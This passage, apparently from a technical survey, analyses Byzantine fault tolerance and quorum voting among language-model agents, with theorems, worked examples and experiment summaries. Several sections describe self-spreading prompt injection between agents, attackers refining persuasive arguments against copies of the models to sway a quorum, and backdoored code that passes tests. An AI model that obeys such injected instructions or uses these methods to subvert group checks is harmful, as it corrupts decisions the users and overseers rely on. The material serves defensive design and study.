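An agent that sincerely repeats a false claim commits an epistemic fault if it endorses the claim, but not if it only reports it. An agent that writes "agent 4 says the answer is 48" is reporting, like a loyal lieutenant who relays a traitor's order. An agent that writes "the answer is 48" is endorsing the claim. Lee and colleagues would call this second agent Byzantine, Aiyer and colleagues would call it altruistic, and Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli would call it non-faulty. The two kinds of statement are easy to confuse in free text, but a protocol can separate them by giving each agent one field for what it heard and another for what it concludes.

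A persuaded agent may later recover. Lee and colleagues describe honest agents that err as "temporary" Byzantine agents, since later rounds may correct them. Whether the lapse matters depends partly on when the program takes the vote and partly on who read the agent's messages in the meantime, because the agent may have convinced others before it recovered. The number of faults also depends on the fault model. Suppose that in a group of seven, three agents lapse one after another for a single round each. Under a model with a fixed set of faulty members, this is three faults, which would require ten members. Under a mobile model, it is one fault at a time, and the limit of Bonnet and colleagues is then only six members, so seven would be enough if the group ran their algorithm.

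Security researchers call it prompt injection when an agent obeys an instruction hidden in a message. For example, a message that looks like a derivation might also tell the agent to answer 48 from now on and to copy the instruction into every reply. Chu describes an experiment in which one doctored image took over more than a million agents as they relayed it to one another. The attacker needed no access to the channels between agents, because each compromised agent passed the payload on in its ordinary messages. Signatures don't stop this, because the messages do come from their stated senders.

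Such an agent should be classed as Byzantine. It follows an attacker's instructions instead of its protocol, and even if it has only voted for 48 so far, the attacker can make it send contradictory messages in the next round. This kind of fault is hard to separate cleanly from persuasion, because a language model receives arguments and orders in the same stream of text. "Any careful solver will answer 48 here" is partly an argument and partly an order. It is safer to classify an agent by what the sender can now make it do than by whether the message looked like reasoning.

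A **weak model that errs unprompted** has an epistemic fault without persuasion, although some experiments label such models Byzantine. A designer can measure this fault in advance. If a model gets one sum in five wrong when it works alone, an adversary cannot raise that rate as long as the model answers before reading anything and the adversary does not choose the sums. The designer cannot measure in the same way how many agents a hostile message will convert. A weak model can also persuade others by accident. If its mistake comes with a convincing derivation, stronger models may adopt it, and the group can end up wrong even when f is zero.

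## Why agreement among honest agents does not make the answer right

A group with no faulty agents can reach a wrong answer without breaking any classical guarantee. Agreement and liveness require only that the agents all reach the same decision. Only the validity condition could connect that decision to the facts, and researchers have proposed many versions of it.

### Four validity conditions

Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *On the Validity of Consensus*, define a validity condition as a function. It takes the list of honest members with their starting values and returns the set of decisions that the group may reach. Neither the question nor its true answer appears anywhere in the definition. Three common conditions fit it, and a fourth does not:

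- *Weak validity* applies only if all n members are honest. If they also start with the same value, they must decide on it.
- *Unanimity* is the basic condition from the generals' problem: a value that all honest members start with must win, whatever the faulty ones do.
- *Honest-input validity* requires the decision to be the starting value of some honest member.
- *External validity* requires the decision to pass a fixed test, such as a check that a payment does not spend the same coin twice.

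Civit and colleagues call the unanimity condition "strong validity", while York University's *Exercise #6* (2008) calls it "weak" and reserves "strong" for the honest-input condition.

For a yes-or-no question, unanimity and honest-input validity are equivalent. If the honest members all hold the same answer, both conditions require that answer. If they disagree, they hold both answers between them, so any decision matches one of them. With three or more possible answers, a decision can satisfy unanimity without matching any honest member's answer. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sensors agreeing on a room's temperature. Honest readings always differ slightly, so unanimity never applies, and the group may settle on the faulty sensor's number.

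Honest agents may agree on a number that nobody proposed. *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (2012) describes a way to agree on a long value one binary digit at a time. Suppose some honest agents hold 42 and others 48, which are 101010 and 110000 in binary. The group can choose either 0 or 1 for each digit on which they differ, so it may end up with 111010, which is 58.

Honest-input validity implies unanimity, which implies weak validity. *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* (Goren, Moses and Spiegelman, 2020) points out that external validity does not fit into this order. Under external validity, honest members that all start with the same value may decide on a different one from a faulty member, as long as it passes the test. Unanimity forbids this, but it allows honest members that start with different values to fall back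 on a default value that is useless to the application.

External validity can also be trivial on its own, because the members could agree in advance on some value that passes. According to *Partial Synchrony for Free* (2024), it becomes a real requirement when the members do not know which values are valid and cannot efficiently work them out. A request for a mathematical proof is an example, since the members cannot agree in advance on a proof that nobody has found.

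### What stronger validity costs

In *Distributed Consensus Revisited*, Neiger (1993) showed that honest-input validity requires more honest agents than ordinary consensus does, and that the number depends on how many answers are possible. If a question has m possible answers, the group can be split into m camps that each start with a different one. If up to f agents can be faulty and no camp has more than f members, any one camp could consist entirely of faulty agents that chose their own starting answer but otherwise follow the protocol. The group may then settle on an answer that no honest agent started with, which violates honest-input validity. The group therefore needs more than m × f agents.

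Strong consensus needs at least nine agents to tolerate two faulty ones on a four-option question, while the one-third limit requires only seven. With ten options it needs 21. On an open-ended question all the agents may give different answers, so no group is large enough. Fitzi and Garay (2002), in *Efficient and Player-Optimal Strong Consensus*, report that the only earlier solution with the smallest possible group needed exponential computation and communication without cryptography. They replaced it with efficient protocols.

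Randomness helps only partly. In an asynchronous network with n = 3f + 1 and all f faulty members active, Goren and colleagues prove that, roughly speaking, no protocol can guarantee a genuine starting value with probability above 1 − f/(n − f), unless all n members, including the faulty ones, received the same starting value. This limit is two thirds for four members and four sevenths for ten, and it approaches one half as the group grows. The protocol must decide after receiving values from n − f members, f of which may be sending an invented value, and it has no way to distinguish those from the rest.

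Designers can accept a weaker guarantee. For numerical estimates, such as a temperature, they can require the decision to fall within the range of the honest agents' starting values. This does not work for multiple-choice questions, because the options have no useful order. Designers can also let the group return "no decision" when it cannot settle on an honest agent's value.

However, weakening the condition doesn't get around the one-third limit. Civit and colleagues study networks that may delay messages for an unknown time before becoming reliable. They prove that when n ≤ 3f, a protocol in such a network can satisfy only trivial conditions, which always permit some fixed decision. Consider three members, one of which may be faulty, and suppose that members 1 and 2 decide v when member 3 stays silent. Members 2 and 3 must then also decide v when member 1 stays silent, whatever values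 they start with. Otherwise, a faulty member 2 could behave as in the first case toward member 1 and as in the second toward member 3, while the network delays messages between those two, and they would decide differently. Since the starting values have no influence, the members could decide v without exchanging any messages.

Above the limit, the members must still be able to settle on a permitted value without knowing who is faulty. Suppose that three of four agents report A, B and C, and the fourth is silent. The silent agent may be faulty, or it may be honest and slow, in which case one of the other three could be faulty. If the agent that reported A is faulty and the silent agent holds B or C, then A is not an honest input. The same could be true of B or C, so no answer is guaranteed to be an honest input. Four members therefore cannot guarantee honest-input validity with three possible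 answers, although they are enough for unanimity. Civit and colleagues prove that, with n > 3f, a protocol exists exactly when a common permitted decision is always available and computable. Even then, any nontrivial validity condition requires a number of messages that grows at least with the square of f.

In a synchronous network with signatures, the minimum group sizes are much further apart:

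| Condition | Smallest possible group | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Weak validity | f + 1 | Constantinescu and colleagues |
| Unanimity | 2f + 1 | *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* |
| Honest-input validity, m answers | At least mf + 1 | The counting argument above |
| External validity | f + 1 | *Make Every Word Count* |

The last figure, from *Make Every Word Count* (2022), is low because an honest member can test a proposed value itself, without relying on how many others support it. Constantinescu and colleagues show that the figure for weak validity rises to 2f + 1 if the same protocol must also work in an asynchronous network, even when no member is faulty in that network.

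### A false answer that satisfies every condition

Suppose four agents must decide whether 2,047 is prime. The number equals 2 to the 11th power minus 1, and it is a common misconception that such numbers are prime whenever the exponent is. All four agents are honest and start with "prime". The group is designed to tolerate one faulty member and needs three matching votes. A program collects four signed votes for "prime" and announces the result.

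The answer "prime" is wrong, because 2,047 is 23 × 89. Agreement and liveness still hold, because the agents agree and the group reaches a decision. Weak validity, unanimity and honest-input validity hold too, because every agent started with "prime". External validity also holds if the test checks only that the answer is one of the two permitted words and carries three genuine signatures.

The classical conditions can even require this error. Suppose the fourth agent is faulty but votes "composite" and supplies the two factors. Unanimity then requires the other three to decide "prime", since all honest agents started with it. A protocol that let the factors change the outcome would violate its specification. A better external test that multiplies any proposed factors would accept the right answer from the faulty agent, but the designer would have to give up unanimity.

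### He and Yu's four results

He and Yu generalize this kind of example in four theorems about groups that approve or reject a proposal. A proposal receives a *certificate* when q validating agents have signed approvals of it. The proposal's correctness is a separate matter, and the protocol need not be able to compute it.

The paper's first theorem is that agreement does not make a certificate correct. The proof assumes that no agents are faulty and that q honest agents approve an incorrect proposal. All signatures are genuine and no agent votes twice, so the certificate is properly formed, and any protocol that satisfies agreement and liveness and accepts such certificates will adopt the proposal.

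The second theorem covers every rule whose only input is the signed votes and the identities of the voters. Such a rule must accept some record of votes, or the group could never decide anything. Suppose it accepts four votes for "prime". Four agents could cast those votes on 2,053, which is prime, and on 2,047, which is not. The rule receives the same votes in both cases, so it accepts both. If nothing restricts the errors of honest agents, they may always vote "prime" on numbers like 2,047, and the rule then accepts the falsehood with probability one. Raising the threshold does not prevent this, even if the rule requires every agent's vote, and neither does giving some agents' votes more weight.

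He and Yu's third theorem concerns copies of one model. Suppose some event makes all the copies approve the same incorrect proposal, and there are enough copies to form a quorum. The proposal then receives a certificate whenever the event occurs, so the risk of a false certificate is at least the probability of the event. Adding copies does not change that probability.

Suppose a model answers 5 percent of yes-or-no questions wrongly, and copies of it decide by majority vote. If their errors were independent, three copies would be wrong on about 0.7 percent of questions and seven copies on about 0.02 percent. But if all copies fail together on 3 percent of questions and their other errors are independent, three copies are wrong on about 3.1 percent and seven on about 3.0 percent. Adding more copies cannot bring the error rate below 3 percent.

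The fourth theorem is that a protocol needs outside *grounding*, meaning something that connects the votes to the facts, to certify only correct proposals. The kinds of grounding He and Yu list are a program that computes whether the proposal is correct, a trusted verifier, independently justified evidence, and a known bound on how many honest agents will approve something false. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a protocol with none of these certifies only correct proposals. But by the second theorem, the protocol can receive the same votes for an incorrect proposal as for a correct one, and it then accepts the incorrect one.

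### How much the theorems add

The constructions are simple, and two of them nearly restate their assumptions. The second theorem places no restrictions on honest agents' errors and its proof uses the worst ones, but nobody who relies on majority voting believes that errors are unrestricted. Under the fourth theorem, a bound on false approvals counts as grounding, so a designer who assumes that honest agents rarely err together has already met its requirement. The theorem therefore does not prove that every group needs a calculator or a test suite.

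The theorems are more useful for identifying the assumption that a voting system depends on. A quorum can settle on a wrong answer when enough agents to fill it make the same mistake on the same question. Benchmark scores don't measure how often this happens, because each score covers only one agent's errors. Two agents may both have excellent scores while sharing all their mistakes. The theorems also hold when there are no faulty agents (f = 0), so no improvement in Byzantine protocols can remove the problem.

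The third theorem is the most practical of the four because a designer can act on it. Its floor applies only when the agents that share a cause of error are numerous enough to form a quorum by themselves. In a group of seven that needs five votes, four copies of one model cannot certify anything without a vote from another agent. Requiring that extra vote helps only if the other three agents do not share the cause.

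The theorem also covers persuasion, because its proof does not depend on where the error comes from. If every copy of a model reads the same misleading derivation, and it convinces all of them on some fraction of questions, that fraction is also a floor on the error rate. The faulty agent can try to raise this floor by writing a better derivation, whereas the floor set by a gap in the training data is fixed.

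### Evidence that models err together

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, hoping that their bugs will not coincide. Knight and Leveson tested this experimentally and found that separately written versions can fail on the same inputs, as He and Yu recall.

According to He and Yu's summary, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that polling language models about what is true can fail to improve on a single sample, and can amplify misconceptions that the models share. For example, if each answer has a 60 percent chance of repeating a popular misconception, a majority vote over 11 answers returns it about 75 percent of the time, and a vote over 101 answers about 98 percent of the time. Voting returns the models' usual answer more reliably, which helps only on questions where that answer is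 right.

Turkmen and colleagues modelled correlated errors in groups of language models and reported that the gains from majority voting level off, whereas they would continue if the errors were independent. Code Triangle, a study of code generation, found that models' programming errors cluster and that their solutions show limited diversity, though mixing models made the results more robust. He and Yu caution that these findings do not establish a universal law, but the findings do undercut the assumption that agents with different names or suppliers err independently. The error rate that voting cannot reduce still has to be measured for each group, on the kind of question it handles.

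A designer has to count how often a whole quorum of agents errs together, because the rate at which pairs err together does not determine this. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time, and any two err together exactly as often as chance predicts. If all three are independent, they are all wrong on one question in eight. But the pairwise rates are the same if the third agent errs when exactly one of the other two does, and only then, in which case all three are never wrong at once. The rates are also the same if the third errs only when the other two are both right or both wrong, and always does then, in which case all three are wrong on one question in four. A whole quorum rarely errs together in a good group, so counting these errors takes many test questions.

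### Grounding in practice

The most direct remedy is a program that checks the answer itself. It can multiply 23 by 89, run a piece of code against tests, or compare a quoted figure with the database it came from. A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if each step follows from fixed rules, however many agents find the proof convincing. With a check of this kind, one correct agent can be enough, because the program rejects a wrong answer even if most agents support it. A faulty agent may still persuade the others, but this does far less harm because it does not change the result of the check.

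The coordinating program has to run the check itself. An agent's statement that the tests passed is only another message, and a persuaded or faulty agent can send a correctly formatted one even if the tests failed.

A check also covers only what somebody has written into it. Code that passes every test may fail on an untested input, and a proof may establish a formal statement that differs subtly from the question the user asked. He and Yu similarly distinguish a correct certificate from a safe action. A proposal can satisfy the written criterion and still do damage if the criterion omits the property that mattered. External validity lets a faulty agent supply the winning value, so an attacker can look for such a proposal, for example a program that passes the tests but contains a back door.

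Evidence grounds an answer less firmly than a complete check does. A signed log entry or a sensor reading can settle a factual dispute if it comes from outside the group and the agents cannot alter it. But if all the agents read the same document, an error in it can lead them all to the same wrong answer. A second report adds support only to the extent that it does not derive from the same source as the first.

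When nobody can check an answer, a designer can estimate how many honest agents will approve a false one by testing the group beforehand on similar questions with known answers. He and Yu propose that this estimate apply only to the exact models, prompts, tools and type of task used in the test. They suggest that it should typically expire after 30 days, and that any change of model should revoke it immediately. If the estimate has lapsed or the question falls outside the tested type, the group should abstain or pass the question to a person.

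He and Yu say a direct check may be unavailable because it would take too many resources, depend too much on context, or lack a precise criterion. Nobody can test a large program on every possible input. Whether an employee should get access to a database may depend on an arrangement that isn't in any document the agents can read. In both cases experts can still label past examples, so a group can measure its error rate. Nobody can verify a forecast today, but the group can measure its error rate on forecasts once the outcomes are known.

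Answers are harder to check when the question has no precise criterion. A program cannot compute whether a summary is fair or which of two hospital policies better balances cost and care, and experts who label past cases may disagree. The agents' votes can be compared with those experts' opinions, which may contain the same mistakes. The system can report how the agents voted and what they disagreed about, but it has no independent basis for certifying the answer as correct.

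## How many persuaded agents a quorum can absorb

Even if nobody can check an answer directly, a vote protects the group as long as too few honest agents support a false answer to complete a quorum. He and Yu calculate how many such agents the vote can tolerate. In their model, a group accepts a proposal once q of its n agents have signed an approval, and an honest agent never signs two conflicting approvals.

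This section uses two numbers in addition to the classical n, f and q. The first, e, is the greatest number of honest agents that will endorse any one false proposal. The second, u, is the greatest number of honest agents whose support for a true proposal is not counted because they reject it, abstain, answer too late, or word their answer so that the program cannot match it with the others. Faulty agents count toward neither number. A persuaded agent counts toward e, and so does a weak model that makes the same mistake unprompted, because the effect on the vote is the same.

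### Three conditions

A false proposal can collect f votes from faulty agents and e votes from honest ones. It cannot complete a quorum if

q > f + e

Two conflicting proposals must not both complete one. As in the classical argument, any two quorums share at least 2q − n agents, and that overlap has to include an honest agent:

2q − n > f

Neither e nor u appears in this condition. A persuaded agent votes for the wrong proposal, but it votes only once, so it cannot help two conflicting proposals both pass.

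A true proposal must be able to pass even if every faulty agent stays silent. Of the n − f honest agents, u may fail to support it, so

q ≤ n − f − u

The first two conditions push the quorum up and the third holds it down. A whole number q that satisfies all three exists exactly when

n ≥ 2f + e + u + 1 and n ≥ 3f + 2u + 1

The first of these is easier to interpret as n − f − e ≥ f + u + 1. The left side is the number of honest agents that resist the false proposal. They must outnumber the faulty agents plus the honest agents that fail to support a true proposal, because the quorum has to be low enough for a true proposal to pass without those f + u votes.

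If honest agents never err, e and u are both zero. The two conditions become n ≥ 2f + 1 and n ≥ 3f + 1, so the classical limit returns, and the only possible quorum in the smallest permitted group is again 2f + 1. That group can absorb up to f persuaded agents without accepting a false proposal, because 2f + 1 exceeds f + e for any e up to f. However, u must then be zero, so every honest agent must support every true proposal.

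### Four agents and ten agents

In the four-agent sum, the quorum is three, so agent 4 has to persuade only two other agents to make 48 the group's decision, even though f is still 1 and n is still 3f + 1. A quorum of four would prevent this, but agent 4 could then block every decision by staying silent.

Larger groups have a real choice. Take ten agents, one of them faulty, and suppose that a true proposal may lose two honest votes. The third condition allows a quorum of at most seven, and the second requires at least six. With a quorum of seven, a false proposal needs six honest votes besides the faulty one, so the group can absorb five persuaded agents. Other values of u give other results:

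| Honest votes a true proposal may lose (u) | Largest workable quorum (q) | Persuaded agents absorbed (e) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | None | None |

The pessimistic rule, which counts every persuaded agent as faulty, requires n ≥ 3(f + e) + 1. With ten agents, f + e can be at most three, so when f = 1 the rule tolerates two persuaded agents instead of five. It is stricter because it allows for the possibility that a persuaded agent signs two contradictory votes, which requires a larger overlap between quorums. He and Yu add that the rule leaves out u, so it does not guarantee that a true proposal will pass.

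### When a persuaded agent counts twice

The figure of five assumes that at most five honest agents will endorse a false proposal, but only two will withhold support from a true one. This may be reasonable for a group that reviews one proposed change at a time and tends to approve too much. But an attacker that can persuade five agents to approve a bad change may also be able to persuade five to withhold approval from a good one.

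When two answers compete, there is no asymmetry at all, because an agent that moves from 42 to 48 counts toward both e and u. He and Yu include a special case of this kind, in which every false endorsement is also lost support. If k agents switch and there are no other errors, both numbers equal k, and the stricter of the two size conditions is

n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1

Ten agents with one faulty member can then absorb three persuaded agents, using a quorum of six. The required group size grows by two for each persuaded agent and by three for each faulty one.

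This formula also determines whether a larger group helps. Suppose a hostile argument converts the same share of honest agents whatever the group's size. Substituting that share for k gives the sizes below, shown next to those from the pessimistic rule.

| Share of honest agents converted | Group must be larger than | Under the pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3f | 3f |
| 10% | 3.5f | 3.9f |
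| 20% | 4.3f | 6f |
| 25% | 5f | 9f |
| One third | 7f | No size is enough |
| Half | No size is enough | No size is enough |

Separating persuaded agents from faulty ones thus moves the breaking point from a third of the honest agents to a half.

### Errors that come together

So far e, the number of honest agents that endorse a falsehood, has been fixed. In practice it varies from question to question, and the risk depends on how often it exceeds the number the quorum can absorb.

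In a group of seven agents with two faulty members and a quorum of five, a false decision requires the two faulty votes and three of the five honest ones. Suppose a hostile argument has a 10 percent chance of swaying each honest agent. If the five react independently, it sways at least three of them on about 0.86 percent of questions. If they all react alike, it sways all five on 10 percent of questions. Each agent is equally persuadable in both cases, but the group's risk is nearly twelve times higher in the second.

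Some patterns are worse than all agents reacting alike. The argument sways an average of 0.5 agents per question. If it always swayed either nobody or exactly three agents, it would produce a false decision on one question in six (16.7 percent), with each agent still swayed 10 percent of the time. When the history of a commercial model is unknown, He and Yu suggest using inequalities that hold under any dependence, such as Markov's. Here, Markov's inequality gives an upper limit of exactly one in six.

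Correlated errors make stalls less likely. When a quorum requires five out of seven agents and the two faulty ones stay silent, one honest rejection blocks a true proposal. If each honest agent has a 10 percent chance of rejecting it, independent errors block it 41 percent of the time and identical errors only 10 percent. Making agents more independent should therefore reduce false decisions but may cause more stalls.

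In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) count shared causes of error instead of wrong agents. Their measure is the smallest number of upstream faults that together reach enough reviewers to complete a quorum. If three of five reviewers read the same stale data feed and three approvals are enough, the measure is one. They prove that it can remain at one however large the group is, and that adding reviewers without raising the quorum never increases it. In an open debate, a faulty agent's message reaches everybody, so that one message can also affect a whole quorum. The measure is cautious because it counts every reviewer a fault can reach, whether or not the fault changes their vote.

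He and Yu also simulated groups of three in which two approvals were enough and one source of evidence was corrupt. When three copies of one model all read the corrupt source, they approved unsafe proposals 97.3 percent of the time. The rate was 96.8 percent when three different models read it, and only 6.7 percent when copies of one model read three separate sources. He and Yu programmed the reviewers' error rates, and the simulated models differed in little more than their labels, so the figures show how the mechanism works but are not evidence about real models.

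Discussion can make agents err together even if they start out independent. He and Yu (2026), in *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, give an example with five agents, each wrong 30 percent of the time, that must agree unanimously. If they vote without talking, all five are wrong on 0.24 percent of questions. If each first adopts the group's average opinion, all five end up with the initial majority's answer. Three wrong agents are then enough to make the whole group wrong, which happens on 16.3 percent of questions. This is still better than one agent alone, but requiring unanimity now prevents far fewer errors.

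The same paper follows this effect round by round in a simplified model, where each opinion is a number and each agent moves a fixed fraction of the way toward the average. Suppose five agents start with independent errors and move halfway each round. After the first round, averaging their opinions improves on a single agent's accuracy only as much as averaging two independent opinions would. After the second, the equivalent number of independent opinions is 1.25. None of these agents is faulty or argues persuasively. A quorum chosen for independent votes may therefore be too low for votes collected after a debate.

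### A cascade

Persuaded agents can also persuade others, which makes e hard to predict from tests of single agents. The numbers in the following example are invented.

In a group of ten agents, two are faulty and assert the same false claim. Each of the eight honest agents permanently adopts the claim once enough other agents assert it. Their thresholds are 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7.

Two agents assert the claim at the start, which persuades the honest agent that requires two. These three then persuade the agent that requires three. The spread stops at four because the next agents require five. Four of the ten agents are now wrong, one more than the classical limit for a group of that size. A quorum of seven still prevents a false decision, since the claim has only four votes, but the six remaining honest agents are too few to pass the true answer.

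If one of the two agents that require five required only four, it would join and bring the number asserting the claim to five. The other agent that requires five would join next, then both that require six, then both that require seven. All ten agents would then assert the falsehood, and no quorum could prevent the group from adopting it.

The honest agents' average requirement fell only from 5.125 to 5, but the number persuaded rose from two to eight. A test that measured each agent's resistance separately and reported the average would hardly distinguish the two groups. To estimate e for a debate, a designer has to run the whole group with that debate's message-passing rules and number of rounds. If the program hid the honest agents' answers from one another until all had voted, only the agent that requires two would convert in either version.

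### Estimating e

In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu propose estimating e and u by having the whole group vote on test proposals with known answers. The tester counts the honest agents that endorsed each false proposal and the honest agents whose support was missing for each true one. The tester then picks an e and a u that these counts rarely exceed, and raises both to allow for the limited sample size. If each bound holds with 95 percent probability, both hold with at least 90 percent probability.

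They illustrate the calculation with 1,000 hypothetical changes to cloud permissions, half of them acceptable, and groups of seven agents with one faulty member. For seven copies of one model, they assume e = 5 and u = 2. A false proposal could then get six votes, so the quorum would have to be seven, but a true proposal is guaranteed only four, so no quorum works. For seven agents drawn from three model families, they assume e = 2 and u = 1, and only a quorum of five satisfies all three conditions. The example shows how diversity would help if it lowered e and u, but it isn't evidence that diversity does lower them, because they chose the numbers.

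The example also falls short of the strongest guarantee, which requires a 95 percent probability that no false proposal in the whole class exceeds e. It only estimates an e that a randomly drawn false proposal exceeds at most 5 percent of the time, so 25 out of 500 false proposals could attract more honest votes than the limit allows. This may be tolerable if proposals arrive at random, but not if an attacker can find and submit one of those 25.

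Showing that failures are very rare requires a very large sample. If the limit holds on all 500 false test proposals, the tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 0.6 percent of such proposals. Showing that it fails less than once in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. A few hundred examples cannot support such a claim, as He and Yu also warn.

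### An adversary that chooses the argument

Persuasion makes the estimate much less reliable, because the adversary selects the arguments after the test. Suppose that a typical hostile argument sways a quorum 1 percent of the time, and that an attacker can try arguments on its own copies of the agents' models. If the attempts are independent, trying 100 different arguments gives the attacker a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker then sends only that argument, so the 1 percent rate, though correct for typical arguments, doesn't apply to the one the group receives.

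The theorems still hold here, since they depend only on e being a true upper limit. But the value chosen for e is no longer justified, because He and Yu require a limit that holds for everything such an attacker might do, and no finite list of test arguments can establish one. Their alternative is to raise f to include the agents that an attacker can influence, for example through injected prompts. This leads back to the pessimistic rule, and the designer still has to know how many such agents there are.

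One of their fallbacks for expired estimates is a conservative threshold, such as the one from the pessimistic rule. It has the same problem, because the formula n ≥ 3(f + e) + 1 also depends on e, whose estimate has expired.

A better test would look for persuasion directly. The adversarial tests in *The Honest Quorum Problem* include poisoned evidence, ambiguous policies, injected instructions and traps aimed at one family of models, but no arguments from other agents, since its agents vote in isolation. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a study of markets in which agents buy and sell services, examines wording that the other party controls and that changes an honest agent's bid or evaluation while the relevant facts stay the same. To test for the same effect in a debate, a tester would give the group the same question and evidence with and without the hostile argument, let an attacker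 revise the argument many times, and record the largest number of honest agents that any version converts. That number would be only a lower bound on the true e, since a better attacker might convert more.

### Whether anybody has measured it

*The Honest Quorum Problem* reports no measurements of e or u. Its evaluation section plans future experiments that would compare groups of identical models with mixed groups on separate families of tasks, and test whether quorums chosen in advance keep false decisions as rare as promised. The plan also specifies which results would count against the theory, such as a finding that mixing models does not lower e.

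*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* comes closer. It specifies a fixed benchmark of 120 tasks, with five repetitions for each task and type of group. Eighty of the tasks are unsafe proposals, each with one corrupted and two truthful packages of evidence. But He and Yu report no runs with actual models. The reviewers in the benchmark also don't see one another's evidence or votes, so it would measure the effect of shared evidence rather than persuasion.

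In *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, He and Yu ran a pilot with five real models and 40 infrastructure incidents. The agents approved an unsafe action in three cases when they debated. A version in which a program verified the agents' evidence approved none, but it also blocked action in all 19 cases where the group should have acted. These figures count the group's decisions, not the honest agents that supported each false proposal, so they can't be used to estimate e.

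That paper's system also "never counts agreeing agents toward a safety quorum" and instead requires evidence from several physically separate sources, such as a database connection, a management interface and a lock service. The models only propose actions and explanations, which ordinary code checks against signed readings. In 465 later test runs where the system's assumptions held, it approved no unsafe actions, whether it used one agent or five. In 75 runs where the testers deliberately broke an assumption, for example by including a faulty safety rule, it approved 47 unsafe actions. Such a system no longer depends much on how many agents an argument can persuade, but it needs sensors and written rules, which a debate about a forecast or a hospital policy doesn't have.

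### Limiting readers instead of persuasion

A designer who cannot estimate how convincing an attacker will be can still limit how many agents it reaches. Suppose at most r honest agents read any one faulty agent's messages, and nobody repeats them to others. Then f faulty agents can persuade at most r × f honest agents, however good their arguments are. He and Yu apply the same reasoning to shared faults. They show that if each fault affects at most r reviewers, it takes at least q/r faults to reach a quorum of q.

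For two competing answers, substituting r × f for k gives n ≥ 3f + 2rf + 1. Ten agents, one of them faulty, can let three honest agents read each message and still guarantee the right decision with a quorum of six, if the honest agents make no other mistakes. Four readers per message would require at least twelve agents. Errors that honest agents make unprompted need a further allowance, which a designer can measure without an adversary.

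This limit holds for every possible argument, which no estimate from testing can do. It also restricts the debate severely, because in a second round a persuaded agent can pass the argument to three new readers. The limit then no longer holds unless the program prevents agents from repeating what they have read.

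## Whether language-model agents agree when the limit says they can

A quorum can form only if enough honest agents settle on the same answer. In a conventional protocol, the update rule ensures this, but prompted agents have only an instruction to agree. Two experiments from 2026 tested how well that instruction works, mostly in groups that satisfy n ≥ 3f + 1. Both asked agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. No number was correct, so the agents only needed to coordinate.

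### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) give each honest agent a random starting number. In every round, each agent proposes a number and publishes a justification of two to four sentences. It can see every agent's proposal and shortened justification from the previous round, along with its own private notes. The agents then vote on whether to stop, and the game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to do so or after 50 rounds without a result.

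A game counts as *valid consensus* if it stops with all honest agents on the same number and that number was an honest agent's starting value. If it stops in any other state, the consensus is invalid, and if it reaches the deadline without stopping, there is no consensus. The agents have no stake in which number wins.

Berdoz and colleagues first ran 600 games without faulty agents, in groups of 4, 8 and 16. All agents used either Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open-weight models. Only 41.6 percent of the games ended in valid consensus. The rate was 67.4 percent with the larger model and 15.8 percent with the smaller one, and games with either model often ran out of time. The rate also fell as groups grew, from 46.6 percent with 4 agents to 33.3 percent with 16.

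A simple program would have won every one of these games. All agents see the same list of proposals, so each could propose its starting number and then adopt the middle number on the list, or the lower of the two middle numbers if the count is even. After one exchange they would all hold the same starting number. Berdoz and colleagues instead told the agents to look at what most of the others were proposing. That gives little guidance at the start, because eight random numbers between 0 and 50 are all different more than half the time. When they are, each agent has to guess where the others will move.

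The wording of the prompt also mattered. Groups using the 14B model reached valid consensus in 59.1 percent of games when the prompt warned that the network might contain malicious agents. With the other version of the prompt, they did so in 75.4 percent of games and took about half as long. That version, as printed, tells the agents that none of them are malicious and urges them to trust one another, although Berdoz and colleagues describe it as not mentioning malicious agents. The 16-point difference is therefore between a warning and a reassurance, and it might be smaller if the warning were compared with a prompt that didn't mention malicious agents at all.

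### Adding faulty agents

Next, Berdoz and colleagues put one to four faulty agents in a group with eight honest ones, all using the 14B model, and ran 25 games for each number of faulty agents. A faulty agent could propose any number and give any justification, but it had to send everybody the same message, so it could not equivocate. The rate of valid consensus collapsed with even one faulty agent. Most failures were deadlocks, and games seldom stopped on an invalid result.

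| Faulty agents | Group size | Smallest group under the one-third limit | Honest votes needed to stop if no faulty agent votes to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 6 of 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 8 of 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | 8 of 8 |

The groups with one, two and three faulty agents are inside the one-third limit, and the group with four is just outside it. However, *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (2019) notes a looser limit for faulty agents that cannot equivocate: 2f + 1 members are enough in a synchronous network where every message reaches everybody. All four groups are large enough, since even four faulty agents require only nine members. Adopting the middle proposal would have produced agreement in all of them.

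The games define success more strictly than these limits do, because they require honest-input validity. Under that requirement, a question with 51 possible answers needs more than 51 agents to tolerate even one faulty agent, by Neiger's counting argument, so no protocol could have guaranteed valid consensus in any of the games with faulty agents. But this limit does not explain the results, because most games ended without agreement rather than with agreement on an invalid number. A group of nine with one faulty agent would have chosen an honest proposal eight times out of nine by jointly picking one at random.

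The stopping vote explains more of the deadlock. With three or four faulty agents that never vote to stop, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round to end the game, so a single hesitant one keeps it going. Each honest agent has to judge whether the honest agents agree without knowing which agents are honest. The prompt is also inconsistent, because one line requires all agents to propose the same number, while a later one requires this only of the honest agents. An agent that follows the stricter line will wait for a faulty agent that never agrees.

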